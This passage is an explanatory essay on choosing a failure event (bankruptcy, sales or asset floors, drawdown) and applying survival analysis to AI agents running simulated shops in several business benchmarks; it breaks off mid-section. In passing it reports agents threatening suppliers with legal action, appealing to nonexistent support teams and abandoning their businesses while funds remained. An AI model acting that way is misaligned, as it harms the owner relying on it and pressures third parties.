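# What should count as failure when an AI agent runs a business with no end date

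## Open-ended roles and what a failure rate requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop. The model reads the situation, calls a tool (to send an email, set a price or check a bank balance), reads the result and chooses its next action. Most tests give the agent a task and check whether it finished. Since 2025, researchers and companies have also put agents in charge of small businesses, mostly simulated and sometimes real, where the work is never finished. An open-ended role is a job like this, in which the agent keeps acting and the results accumulate.

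Anyone who gives an agent such a role will want to know how long it is likely to last. The methods engineers use to estimate this for pumps, and doctors for patients, also work well enough for agents. But someone must first decide which event counts as the end of the agent's successful operation, known as the failure event. It could be bankruptcy, results falling below some minimum, the agent giving up or starting to repeat itself without making progress, the agent forming a false belief about stock or money, or the owner deciding to step in. These events can happen months apart in a single run.

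### Episodic and continuing tasks

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has long distinguished episodic tasks from continuing ones. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call a task episodic when it breaks naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, each of which ends in a terminal state. A continuing task has no terminal state. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the tests that researchers now give to language-model agents. Repairing a reported software bug is episodic, because the run ends with a repair that either passes its tests or fails them. Trading a portfolio and running a shop are continuing, and the score is whatever has accumulated when somebody checks.

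An episodic task ends in success or failure, however long it takes, but a continuing task has no end except the point at which the experimenter stops observing it. Every simulated business has to be stopped at some point because nobody can pay for an endless run, and it is easy to mistake that cutoff for the completion of a task. A shop that is still trading on day 365 of a 365-day simulation hasn't completed anything, and it might have gone out of business on day 366.

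### The parts of a failure rate

A failure rate requires a unit at risk, meaning the thing that can fail. For agents this is normally one run, in which one model, with its tools and instructions, is in charge of one business. The rate also requires a starting time, usually the moment the agent takes over, and a clock, such as days or messages. The choice of clock can change which agent lasted longer. If one agent mostly waits and fails on day 100 after 200 messages, while a busier one fails on day 30 after 600, the first lasted longer in days but not in messages. Finally, the rate requires a definition of the failure event and a rule for runs that end before it happens. Statisticians call such a run censored, and its failure time is known only to be later than the last moment of observation.

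With these in place, two functions describe how long runs last. Let T be the time at which the failure event occurs. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not yet failed by time t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The hazard rate h(t) is the probability that a run fails in period t, given that it had not failed before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

When time comes in separate periods, such as days or months, the hazard is a probability between zero and one and "rate" is a slight misnomer, a point that the medical-statistics tutorial *Survival prediction models* makes in its definition. To survive t periods a run has to get through each of them in turn, so the two functions are linked by a product:

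S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In a hypothetical set of ten runs of a simulated shop, one fails in the first month and one in the second. The testing budget then runs out for four of the eight survivors, and one of the other four fails in the third month.

| Month | Runs at risk | Failures | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
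| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The estimate of three-month survival is 60%. Counting the four interrupted runs as successes would give 70%, and excluding them would give 50%. The 60% estimate includes each run for as long as someone observed it, which is the idea behind the standard Kaplan–Meier method. It assumes that the four interrupted runs faced the same risk in the third month as the four that continued. If the experimenter had stopped them because they seemed to be doing badly, 60% would be too high.

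### Two studies with a ready-made event

Some research on AI agents already uses these methods, and in the best-known case the failure event was not in dispute. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and recorded how long people needed for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed the results, counting a failed task as the event and measuring time by how long a human would need for the task, regardless of how long the agent took. He found that a constant hazard per human-minute fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two.

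A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life H, as with a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the data, the 50% length was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% length is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He suggested that the pattern arises because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He left open whether any of this holds outside METR's tasks.

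The constant rate did not last long. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up after a reanalysis with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter equals one when the hazard is constant and is lower when the hazard falls. The agents clustered around 0.6 and humans came out at about 0.37. Then Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves of this kind cannot support the new conclusion either. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard, high for some tasks and low for others. Averaging over them produces a curve whose hazard appears to fall, although it falls in no single task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.)

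Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because the difficulty is the same each time. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's repeated runs. For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the evidence went against a flat or falling hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. One of these is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task, and METR never observed the same task at two lengths.

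That last point is easier to study in a shop, because an analyst can watch the same run on day 10 and again on day 100. The averaging problem still applies. If an analyst pools runs of strong and weak agents, the weak ones drop out early and the pooled hazard falls, even if no agent became steadier with experience. The people who disagree about the shape of the hazard all fully agree on what failing means.

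The second study is closer in form to an open-ended role because the agent has to sustain a behavior over time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or claims a reward. Claiming earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two. The failure event is the first claim, and a run that reaches step 20 without one is censored there. The experiment covered 84,540 runs across eight models, most of them small or older.

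By the reported percentages, 17.6% of runs ended in a claim, 6.2% at the first step. (The paper's raw count of 14,025 claims gives 16.6%; the headline figure may be an average over experimental conditions.) The hazard was therefore 0.062 at step one and averaged roughly 0.007 per step over the next 19. A success rate of 82% alone would hide this pattern. More than four-fifths of the runs never claimed, so the survival curve never drops to one half, and the median time to failure, if it exists, lies beyond the end of the experiment. The hazard also depended heavily on the instructions. Telling the agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by about 8.7. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the setting is not a proxy for real deployment, but the measurement is very clean because the designers fixed the payoffs and so defined what counted as a lapse.

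### Why a shop offers no such event

Both studies defined the event they would count before the first run. A program can detect a failed task or a claimed reward without any judgement, and both are final. Most of what can go wrong in a shop takes judgement to detect and isn't final.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first widely used simulation of a business run by an agent, has examples of both difficulties. The most valuable business that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built in five attempts finished with no more cash than it had started with, because the agent had spent its money on inventory. A rule that treated low cash as failure would have counted this run as a failure, even though it was the best of the five. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and stopped doing useful work. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that its goods had arrived,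 had the machine restocked and made some sales. Whether that run failed depends on whether a failure has to be permanent, which the analyst has to decide because the simulation doesn't specify it.

Even a simple measure, such as when sales stop, can mislead. The paper lists the average number of days until each model stopped selling, with 71 for GPT-4o mini and 67 for a human volunteer. But the volunteer was still selling when the five-hour test ended, so 67 is a censored time, or lower bound, and does not show that GPT-4o mini lasted longer.

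### The two simulations

Most of the evidence on the rival definitions comes from two simulated businesses. In *Vending-Bench* the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep one vending machine in place. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices. It instructs a second AI agent to do physical tasks, such as filling the machine or collecting the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula that includes price, season and weather determines what customers buy. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, although it can keep notes. The score is net worth at the end, which counts cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

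Backlund and Petersson gave each model five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent went bankrupt. Because the cap applies to messages, an agent that does more each day reaches it after fewer simulated days. The longest run, at 222 days, was by o3-mini, which had long stretches in which it did little but wait for the next morning. If time is measured in simulated days, the censoring time therefore depends on the behaviour under study, and the 60% estimate above had to assume that it doesn't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the records of how they went wrong are still among the most detailed available.

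*E-Commerce Bench*, from August 2026, is larger and tests much newer models. The agent receives 100,000 yuan and a merchant account on a simulated Chinese marketplace, with products and suppliers modelled on data from Taobao and Tmall. It has 365 days to end up with as much money as it can, and may run up to four online stores at once. It haggles with suppliers, roughly a quarter of whom are fraudulent, and has to ship orders, handle returns and keep enough in the bank to cover its daily charges while sales revenue sits in escrow for nine days. Customers' behaviour and suppliers' pricing decisions follow fixed formulas, and a language model supplies only the wording of the suppliers' messages. Two runs with identical actions therefore end with the same amount of money, and bad luck in the market explains very little of the difference between runs.

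Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, tested 18 models, including four of Alibaba's own, with five runs each. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy and the other 80 lasted the full year. Those 80 are all censored for bankruptcy on the same day, which makes the data easier to handle than *Vending-Bench*'s. But five runs per model is very few. A model with a 45% chance of going bankrupt within the year would still avoid bankruptcy in all five runs about one time in twenty.

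Neither simulation settles which event should count as failure, and a typical failing run in *Vending-Bench* shows why the choice is difficult. As Backlund and Petersson describe it, the agent misreads a delivery notice and believes goods have arrived while they are still on their way. It gets an error when it tries to restock, then tries to solve a problem that would have resolved itself, perhaps by appealing to a support team that doesn't exist or by threatening the supplier with legal action. The machine stands empty, sales stop, and the daily fee reduces the cash balance.

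That last stage can take a long time. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, which covered about 18 simulated days, the agent sold nothing and declared the business closed. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. If false beliefs count as failure, the run failed at the misread notice. If abandonment or fruitless loops count, it failed at the detour. Under a minimum sales requirement, the failure would come somewhat later, and under a bankruptcy test it might come months after the experiment had stopped. An attentive owner could have stepped in at any point.

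## Bankruptcy as the failure event

Bankruptcy takes less judgement to detect than any other candidate. A business is bankrupt when it can no longer pay its charges. A simulation's rules define this exactly, so a program can test for it each morning by reading the bank balance, and two analysts with the same log will get the same date. Bankruptcy also ends the run, so nobody has to decide whether a later recovery, like Gemini 2.0 Flash's, cancels the failure.

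The agents also know about the condition in advance. The instructions in *E-Commerce Bench* state that ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance will end the simulation, and the agent gets a reminder whenever its balance no longer covers the day's operating cost. An analyst who counts bankruptcies therefore judges the agent by a rule it was given, which is fairer than using a standard devised after reading the logs.

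Bankruptcy also comes close to what an owner fears most, losing the money. Fan and colleagues checked their 90 runs for ten recurring kinds of mistake, such as paying a fraudulent supplier, accepting a seller's opening price or letting orders lapse, and concluded that only bankruptcy destroys the starting capital. If the first payment to a fraudster counted as failure, the most profitable agent in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have failed. It sent about 18% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers and still finished with 14 times its starting capital.

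### What counts as bankruptcy

A *Vending-Bench* run ends early once the agent has failed to pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. *E-Commerce Bench* has a similar rule. At eight each morning the program deducts the day's charges, records the bank balance b(d) before the agent can act, and updates a count u(d) of consecutive overdrawn mornings:

u(d) = u(d − 1) + 1 if b(d) < 0

u(d) = 0 if b(d) ≥ 0

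The run ends when the count reaches ten. Charges come out before any revenue comes in, so the test checks the balance at its lowest point of the day. The agent can look up its balance, but no tool shows the count.

One morning at zero or above resets the count, so the spacing of overdrafts matters as well as their number. A Claude Opus 4.6 run had fifteen scattered overdrafts and survived the year, although ten in a row would have finished it. (Seventeen of the 90 runs were overdrawn at some point, and ten of those went bankrupt.)

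*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) allows no grace period and ends the run as soon as funds drop below zero. The agent runs a simulated startup with eight employees and $200,000, which earns money by completing contracts for six clients. About a third of clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The company pays salaries on the first business day of each month, and every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. Under *YC-Bench*'s rule, the Opus 4.6 run would have ended at the first of its fifteen overdrafts.

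He et al. gave 12 models three one-year runs each, and their counts add up to 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, or 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had none. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went bankrupt once each, and the other six models twice each. With only three runs per model, the difference between one bankruptcy and two means very little. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 with two bankruptcies, so its surviving run must have finished with roughly $300,000, about 50% more than it started with.

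The paper attributes 47% of the bankruptcies to agents' failure to spot adversarial clients. That can't be a simple count of the 14 bankruptcies, because six would be 43% and seven would be 50%. The figure may be a share of failed contracts, which the paper also breaks down by cause, and "about half" is a safer reading.

An agent can avoid bankruptcy despite weaknesses in how it runs a business. Gemini 3 Flash never went bankrupt in three runs, yet it repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start the work, advance the clock. It rarely inspected a contract first, accepted 12 from adversarial clients in a run, and failed every one. He and colleagues conclude that it avoided bankruptcy because it completed enough other work to absorb the losses. It finished with an average of $394,000, which might satisfy an owner, but avoiding bankruptcy in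 these runs would be poor evidence that the agent could cope with thinner margins.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) is harsher still. The agent runs a startup for 500 days, and most leading models struggle to reach the end without going bankrupt. Bankruptcy occurs in 11% of runs in one simulation and 39% in another, and is common in a third, so it is at least frequent enough to study. But the three simulations also differ in how much money the agent starts with and how fast fixed costs use it up, so the percentages can't be compared as measures of the agents alone.

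### How a solvent shop can go bankrupt

*E-Commerce Bench* divides the agent's money among a bank account, an escrow account and a marketplace wallet, and only the bank balance counts towards the bankruptcy test. All costs, including the full price of any stock, come out of the bank account immediately. When a customer buys something, the payment goes into escrow once the agent ships the item, less a 2% commission. Nine days later it moves to the wallet, where it stays until the agent withdraws it to the bank.

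Fan and colleagues follow one order of 40 accessories through this system. The agent pays ¥2,447 on the day it places the order and gets the first cash back on day 16.

In a hypothetical case with the same delay, an agent spends nearly all its capital on good stock on day 1 and keeps ¥1,000 in the bank. Storage, freight and store costs come to ¥500 a day.

| Morning | Bank balance | Overdrawn mornings in a row |
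|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | ¥500 | 0 |
| Day 3 | ¥0 | 0 |
| Day 4 | −¥500 | 1 |
| Day 13 | −¥5,000 | 10: bankrupt |
| Day 16 | first revenue would have reached the bank | |

The business closes three days too early even if its goods are selling at an excellent margin and far more than ¥5,000 is in escrow by day 13. Accountants would call it illiquid (short of ready cash) rather than insolvent (owing more than it has).

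In the actual runs too, some businesses went bankrupt while escrow and the wallet held enough money to cover the overdraft. Fan and colleagues report that total assets, which they define as the sum of the three accounts without stock, fell below zero in six of the 90 runs. Ten runs went bankrupt, so this must have happened in at least four of them.

Across all the runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings, not counting the final morning of each bankrupt run. On 66 of those mornings, the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall. A withdrawal is free and takes ten minutes of the agent's ten-hour working day. Fan and colleagues describe these overdrafts as avoidable but caution that the bankruptcies may not have been, because a run might have gone bankrupt later anyway.

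An owner who lost a business this way would certainly call it a failure, so bankruptcy can still count as the failure event despite the overdrafts. But the overdrafts affect what a bankruptcy rate can predict, because a single line of code that emptied the wallet every night would prevent some of these failures without making the agent any better at running a shop.

### Fast and slow bankruptcies

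Two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, so their overdrafts must have begun on day 8. In one, the agent received a reminder as early as 3 January that its balance was below the ¥460 it needed for the day. No run by any model had money in its wallet before day 15. These two closed about ¥10,500 in debt, having sold nothing.

The other three GPT-5.5 runs lasted the whole year and finished with about ¥1.18 million each, a figure calculated from the published average. Only GPT-5.6 Sol did better on average. In survival analysis terms, GPT-5.5's estimated survival drops to 60% on day 17 and stays there until day 365. The timing is more informative than the 60% because it suggests that the danger lay in how the agent spent its opening capital. An owner could reduce that danger by limiting purchases in the first two weeks.

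A Qwen3.5-Plus run went bankrupt much more slowly. The agent opened four stores on the first day of the year and soon put about three-fifths of its capital into stock that it never managed to sell. Half of its 24 purchase orders went to fraudulent suppliers, and the storage fee rose as the goods aged.

| Date | Bank balance | Units in warehouse | Daily storage fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | ¥65,101 | 0 | ¥0 |
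| 22 January | ¥29,070 | 1,028 | ¥74 |
| 1 April | ¥18,892 | 1,637 | ¥251 |
| 1 May | ¥15 | 1,570 | ¥426 |
| 2 May | −¥772 | 1,568 | ¥426 |
| 11 May | −¥3,968 | 291 | ¥57 |

The day before the count ran out, the agent sold off the stock of three stores but raised too little. The wallet held ¥2,622 on 11 May, so even withdrawing it to the bank would have left the balance more than ¥1,300 short. The rule correctly recorded the business as insolvent, but about four months after the January purchases that caused the insolvency.

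The date of a bankruptcy depends on how long the remaining money lasts after a damaging mistake. The GPT-5.5 runs failed on day 17 and the Qwen run on day 131, but in both cases the damaging decisions came in January. A survival curve based on bankruptcy will therefore date the failure of an agent's judgement too late, and by a different amount in each run.

An agent can lower its risk of bankruptcy by investing less, so an owner who chose an agent on its bankruptcy record alone might get one that leaves most of the capital in the bank. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh of the 18 by final assets. The two biggest earners held the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol was overdrawn on seven mornings across its five runs.

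### An agent that does nothing

In *Vending-Bench*, even an agent that invests nothing can pay the $2 daily fee from its initial $500 for 250 days. It misses its first payment on day 251 and goes bankrupt on day 260. The longest run Backlund and Petersson report lasted 222 days, so an agent that did nothing would not have failed by going bankrupt within the length of any of their runs.

An agent that did nothing but ask for the next day would go bankrupt on day 260, well within the 2,000-message limit. But only tool calls move simulated time forward, so an agent that stops using its tools never reaches that day. The 18-day Claude 3.5 Sonnet run lasted 1,076 messages, most of them sent after the agent had given up. Another thousand such messages would not have brought it any closer to bankruptcy.

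For an idle agent the arithmetic is simple. If K is the starting capital, c the fixed cost per day and g the number of consecutive missed payments that ends the run, bankruptcy comes on day

T = K/c + g

Nothing in this formula describes the agent. Its results differ widely between simulations, and between the variations on *Vending-Bench* that Backlund and Petersson tried with GPT-4o mini.

| Setting | Starting capital | Fixed cost | Bankruptcy if the agent does nothing |
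|---|---|---|---|
| *Vending-Bench*, standard | $500 | $2 a day | day 260 |
| *Vending-Bench*, less capital | $100 | $2 a day | day 60 |
| *Vending-Bench*, more capital | $2,500 | $2 a day | day 1,260 |
| *Vending-Bench*, higher fee | $500 | $5 a day | day 110 |
| *Vending-Bench*, no fee | $500 | none | never |
| *E-Commerce Bench*, no store | ¥100,000 | ¥1,000 a day after the first week | about day 117 |
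| *E-Commerce Bench*, one empty store | ¥100,000 | ¥60 a day | not within the year |
| *YC-Bench* | $200,000 | about $47,000 a month | fifth payroll |

The *YC-Bench* figure is an estimate from the midpoints of the salary ranges. In that simulation, an agent can't avoid bankruptcy by stopping the clock, because the program advances it after five idle turns.

In the tests with GPT-4o mini, these settings affected sales as well as the date of bankruptcy. With $100, the agent sold far fewer goods because it had less time to place an order before the fee used up its money. With $2,500, it sold slightly more, though the five runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100, so an agent that bought nothing and waited would have outlasted them all.

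The bankruptcy definition works least well in the test with no fee. Sales did not rise when the fee was removed, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of trying to sell anything. With no fee to miss, the survival rate under the bankruptcy rule would be 100% whatever the agent did.

*E-Commerce Bench* partly closes this gap by penalizing complete inactivity. After the first week, an agent with no store open pays ¥1,000 a day. But an agent can avoid the charge by opening a single store of the cheapest kind and leaving it empty. The store costs ¥500 to open and ¥60 a day to run, so the agent would finish the year with about ¥77,600. Three of the 18 tested models finished with less on average. The analyst would record a censored run with no failure, even though the agent had never sold anything.

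The length of the run matters for the same reason. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to *Vending-Bench*, lasts a full simulated year. In a run of that length with the original $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, an agent that did nothing but wait would go bankrupt 105 days before the end, though it would survive a 222-day run.

Bankruptcy can still be used to compare agents within one simulation, where they all start with the same capital and face the same charges. But a bankruptcy rate should be reported with those figures. An owner who wants to apply the result to a real business should compare how many days of fixed costs the test business could cover at the start with how many the real one can cover. He et al. say they chose settings that were difficult enough without being unfair to leading models. That is sensible for a test, but it means the 39% depends partly on their choice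 of settings.

### An unresolved point in *Vending-Bench*

Backlund and Petersson write that every model went bankrupt in some runs, which is hard to reconcile with their results table. The lowest net worth in the table is $157.25, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and several models never fell below $400.

An agent can run short of cash while its net worth is still well above zero, because net worth includes unsold stock but the daily fee must be paid in cash. In one Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the agent bought $272.50 of goods, never noticed that they had arrived, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier while the daily fee drained its funds. Haiku's lowest net worth in five runs was $264, so this run must have ended with at least that much, presumably almost all of it in goods the agent believed it didn't have.

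The explanation works less well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which both had a lowest net worth of $476. Sonnet had $476 in cash left in its 18-day run, so it did not go bankrupt in that run under the simulation's rule. To go bankrupt in any other run, it would have needed to hold at least $476 in stock while having no money to pay a $2 fee for ten days. That is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if it happened to both models.

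In that sentence, "bankrupt" probably refers loosely to a business that had stopped functioning. The results table doesn't list bankruptcies, so readers can't check this. *Vending-Bench* defines bankruptcy clearly, but someone would have to count the bankruptcies in the original logs to get a usable rate.

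## Falling below a performance floor

An agent that opens one store, leaves it empty and finishes the year with ¥77,600 never goes bankrupt, but no owner would say it had run a shop. People give someone a role to get certain results. On this view, the agent has failed once those results stop, even if it still has money.

Reliability engineers take the same view of machines. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary for the field defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". A pump that must deliver 100 litres a minute but now delivers 40 has failed, even if its motor still runs. The vocabulary also distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is the state that follows it. Poor sales are a state, so an analyst who wants to calculate a failure rate needs a rule for deciding the date on which they count as a failure.

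A pump's data sheet states its required performance, but the agents in these simulations have mostly been told to make as much money as possible, which sets no minimum. The analyst has to choose one and therefore, unlike with a bankruptcy test, judges the agent by a standard it was never given.

### The four choices in a floor rule

A floor rule needs a measure, a threshold, a number of days to average over, and a length of time that the shortfall has to last. Let x(d) be the measured result on day d, such as units sold or profit. Its average over the latest w days is

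m(d) = (x(d) + x(d − 1) + … + x(d − w + 1)) / w

The run fails once m(d) has been below the threshold θ for k days in a row. The first of those k days is the onset date, and the last is the confirmation date. *E-Commerce Bench* uses a rule of this kind to test for bankruptcy. A run fails when its bank balance, with no averaging, has been below zero for ten days in a row.

Averaging performance and waiting before counting a shortfall as failure both prevent false alarms, but they also delay the detection of real failures. A hypothetical shop normally sells 10 units a day and counts as failed if its average stays below 5 a day for 14 days. On day 50, the shop either stops selling for good or closes for a two-week holiday.

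| Averaging window | Sales stop for good | Two-week holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | failure confirmed on day 63 | false alarm on day 63 |
| 7 days | failure confirmed on day 66 | false alarm on day 66 |
| 30 days | failure confirmed on day 78 | no alarm |

The 30-day window avoids counting the holiday as a failure, but it takes 15 days longer than the daily figures to confirm the real failure. It also dates the start of that failure to day 65, although sales stopped on day 50. An analyst who wants to know what the agent did wrong should therefore go back to the daily figures once the rule has detected a failure.

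### Days until sales stop

The simplest floor is zero sales. Backlund and Petersson recorded the average number of days before each model stopped selling, and what share of the run that was. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models they tested, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

| Operator | Days until sales stop | Share of run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% |
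| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% |
| Human | 67 | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% |

Here a shortfall counts as failure only if it lasts until the end of the run. Nobody can apply that rule while a shop is still open, because later sales could end the shortfall.

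The human's time of 67 days is censored, meaning the run ended before a failure was observed, so it counts as 100.0% of the run. The human ranks fourth by number of days but first by share of the run.

Censored times also distort a model's average if it was still selling when it reached the 2,000-message cap. Suppose an agent stops selling on days 20, 40 and 60 in three runs, and is still selling when two more runs reach the cap on days 110 and 120. The average is 70 days, but the last two figures are only lower bounds, so a higher cap would raise the average even with the same agent. A survival curve that treats those two runs as censored gives a median of 60 days under either cap.

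The percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini may not be simple averages over the five runs. Each model had a run in which it sold nothing. If that run scores zero, the average can't exceed 80%, yet both percentages do. Backlund and Petersson may have divided the average number of selling days by the average run length, or left out the runs without a sale.

A sales floor also doesn't measure whether the sales made money. GPT-4o kept selling for 65 days and finished with $335 on average, below the $500 it started with. Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after 15 days and finished with $572.

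### Starting capital as the threshold

An owner might simply require that the agent not lose money. In *E-Commerce Bench*, three models started with ¥100,000 and finished with less on average: Kimi K2.6 with ¥70,000, Qwen3.6-Plus with ¥47,000 and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. The first two never went bankrupt. Kimi K2.6's results varied so little (a standard deviation of ¥14,000) that all five of its runs must have ended below ¥100,000. All five would be failures under the owner's requirement, though none would be if failure meant bankruptcy.

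*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. An agent runs a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, with 96 products and demand modelled on sales records from the grocery chain Dominick's. It starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. A run ends after ten consecutive days of negative funds, so an agent that did nothing would last until day 60. Two models lasted all 180 days, but both ended below the 30,000 they started with.

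An earlier version of *RetailBench* shows that days survived can be a poor measure of performance. In its easiest setting, the agent started with 10,000 and paid 250 a day in rent, and the run ended after five days of unpaid rent. An agent that never placed an order would therefore last about 45 days. GLM-4.6 and Kimi-K2 lasted only slightly longer, averaging between 48 and 58 days across four ways of organising the agent, while GPT-5.2 averaged between 56 and 81.

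Starting capital is a poor threshold when the business is easy to keep solvent. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent runs an online shop for 365 days. The agent holds no stock, because a supplier ships each item after a customer orders it. The products and their demand come from records of 98,843 real listings on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan security deposit. Fines for problems such as late shipments and stockouts come out of the cash first and then the deposit, and the shop closes permanently when the deposit reaches zero.

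The business pays no rent, so an agent that listed nothing would keep its starting 3,000 yuan and never close. Shi and colleagues tested eight models in each of two agent frameworks and ran each combination three times. All 48 runs lasted the full year. On average, each of the 16 combinations finished with more than twice its starting capital, so neither a bankruptcy rule nor a 3,000-yuan threshold would separate them.

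### The agent's own past

Investors often track drawdown, the fall from the highest value an investment has reached. Fan and colleagues use it to rank solvency. If A(d) is total assets on day d and P(d) is the highest value so far, their measure is

drawdown = (largest value of P(d) − A(d) during the run) / (highest A(d) during the run)

Dividing the loss by peak assets avoids penalising large businesses for having more to lose. Five models lost more than half of their peak assets on average.

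| Model | Average drawdown | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 97.9% | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.1% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58.3% | none |

These include all four models that ever went bankrupt. The overlap between the two definitions is partly automatic, because a bankrupt run loses nearly everything and so raises the model's average drawdown. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs ended about ¥10,500 in debt, a drawdown of roughly 110%. For the model's average to be 59.1%, its other three runs must have averaged only about 25% (or 32% if losses are capped at 100%). That is close to the 27.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest earner.

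Qwen3.6-Plus is the more useful case because its average drawdown was high even though none of its runs went bankrupt. A drawdown floor detects these heavy losses, which a bankruptcy test misses.

But an agent can have a low drawdown because its business never grew. The single empty store that ends the year with ¥77,600 has a drawdown of 22.4%, which is lower than those of 13 of the 18 models and lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A drawdown floor therefore has to be combined with a minimum level of business. It also rises with every good month, which holds a successful agent to an increasingly high standard.

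A performance floor based on growth is stricter than one based on assets. Fan and colleagues found that growth dropped after the first quarter and did not recover by the end of the year. In their simulation, each additional product takes some sales from similar ones, and each store can absorb only so much demand. A slowdown may therefore mean that the agent has filled its market, which a floor based on first-quarter growth would count as failure.

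### People, scripts and ideal policies

Human performance is a reasonable standard because a person might otherwise do the agent's work. Three people with no experience of e-commerce each ran the *MerchantBench* shop for the full simulated year, which took them five days. They finished with 217,610 yuan on average. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes framework, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27% of that. If the threshold were half the human result, all 16 combinations would fail on their averages. An owner would learn that people are better at the job, but not which agent to choose.

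Shi and colleagues also ran a simple script that each day removed products with supplier problems or no sales for a week, and replaced them using keywords from the daily market report. It finished with 24,480 yuan on average, and six of the 16 combinations did worse. The script's result is probably the best threshold for most owners, because a script costs almost nothing to run and there is little reason to pay for an agent that can't beat it.

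The hardest standard is an ideal policy, but nobody knows the ideal policy for a realistic shop. *RetailBench* compares its agents with an "oracle", a fixed set of rules with access to supplier quality scores and the effects of news events, both hidden from the agents. The earlier version of the paper called its hand-written policy an approximate upper bound, but in the current version Zhang and colleagues caution that the oracle is not optimal.

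The oracle orders or reprices 38 products a day. In the longest-surviving run of each model, the agents managed between 0.95 and 7.89, so all of them would fall below a threshold set at even a quarter of the oracle's activity. If they all fail in the first period, the hazard for that period is 1 and the analyst learns nothing about how long they last. Part of the gap may not matter, because the oracle resets the price of nearly every product in its range every day, whether or not the price needs changing.

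### Measuring activity instead of results

An agent can stop doing its job properly months before its results get noticeably worse. In *MerchantBench*, a new listing reaches full exposure after 14 days and then slowly loses traffic. By the published formula, its exposure halves about 88 days after the peak. If an agent stopped replacing old products, sales would decline only gradually, and profit might stay above the floor for a whole quarter.

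Shi and colleagues therefore measure activity as well. The agent gets a turn every 12 hours, which makes 60 turns in 30 days. Their Sustained Window Rate is the share of turns with at least one tool call, taken over the least active 30-day period of the run:

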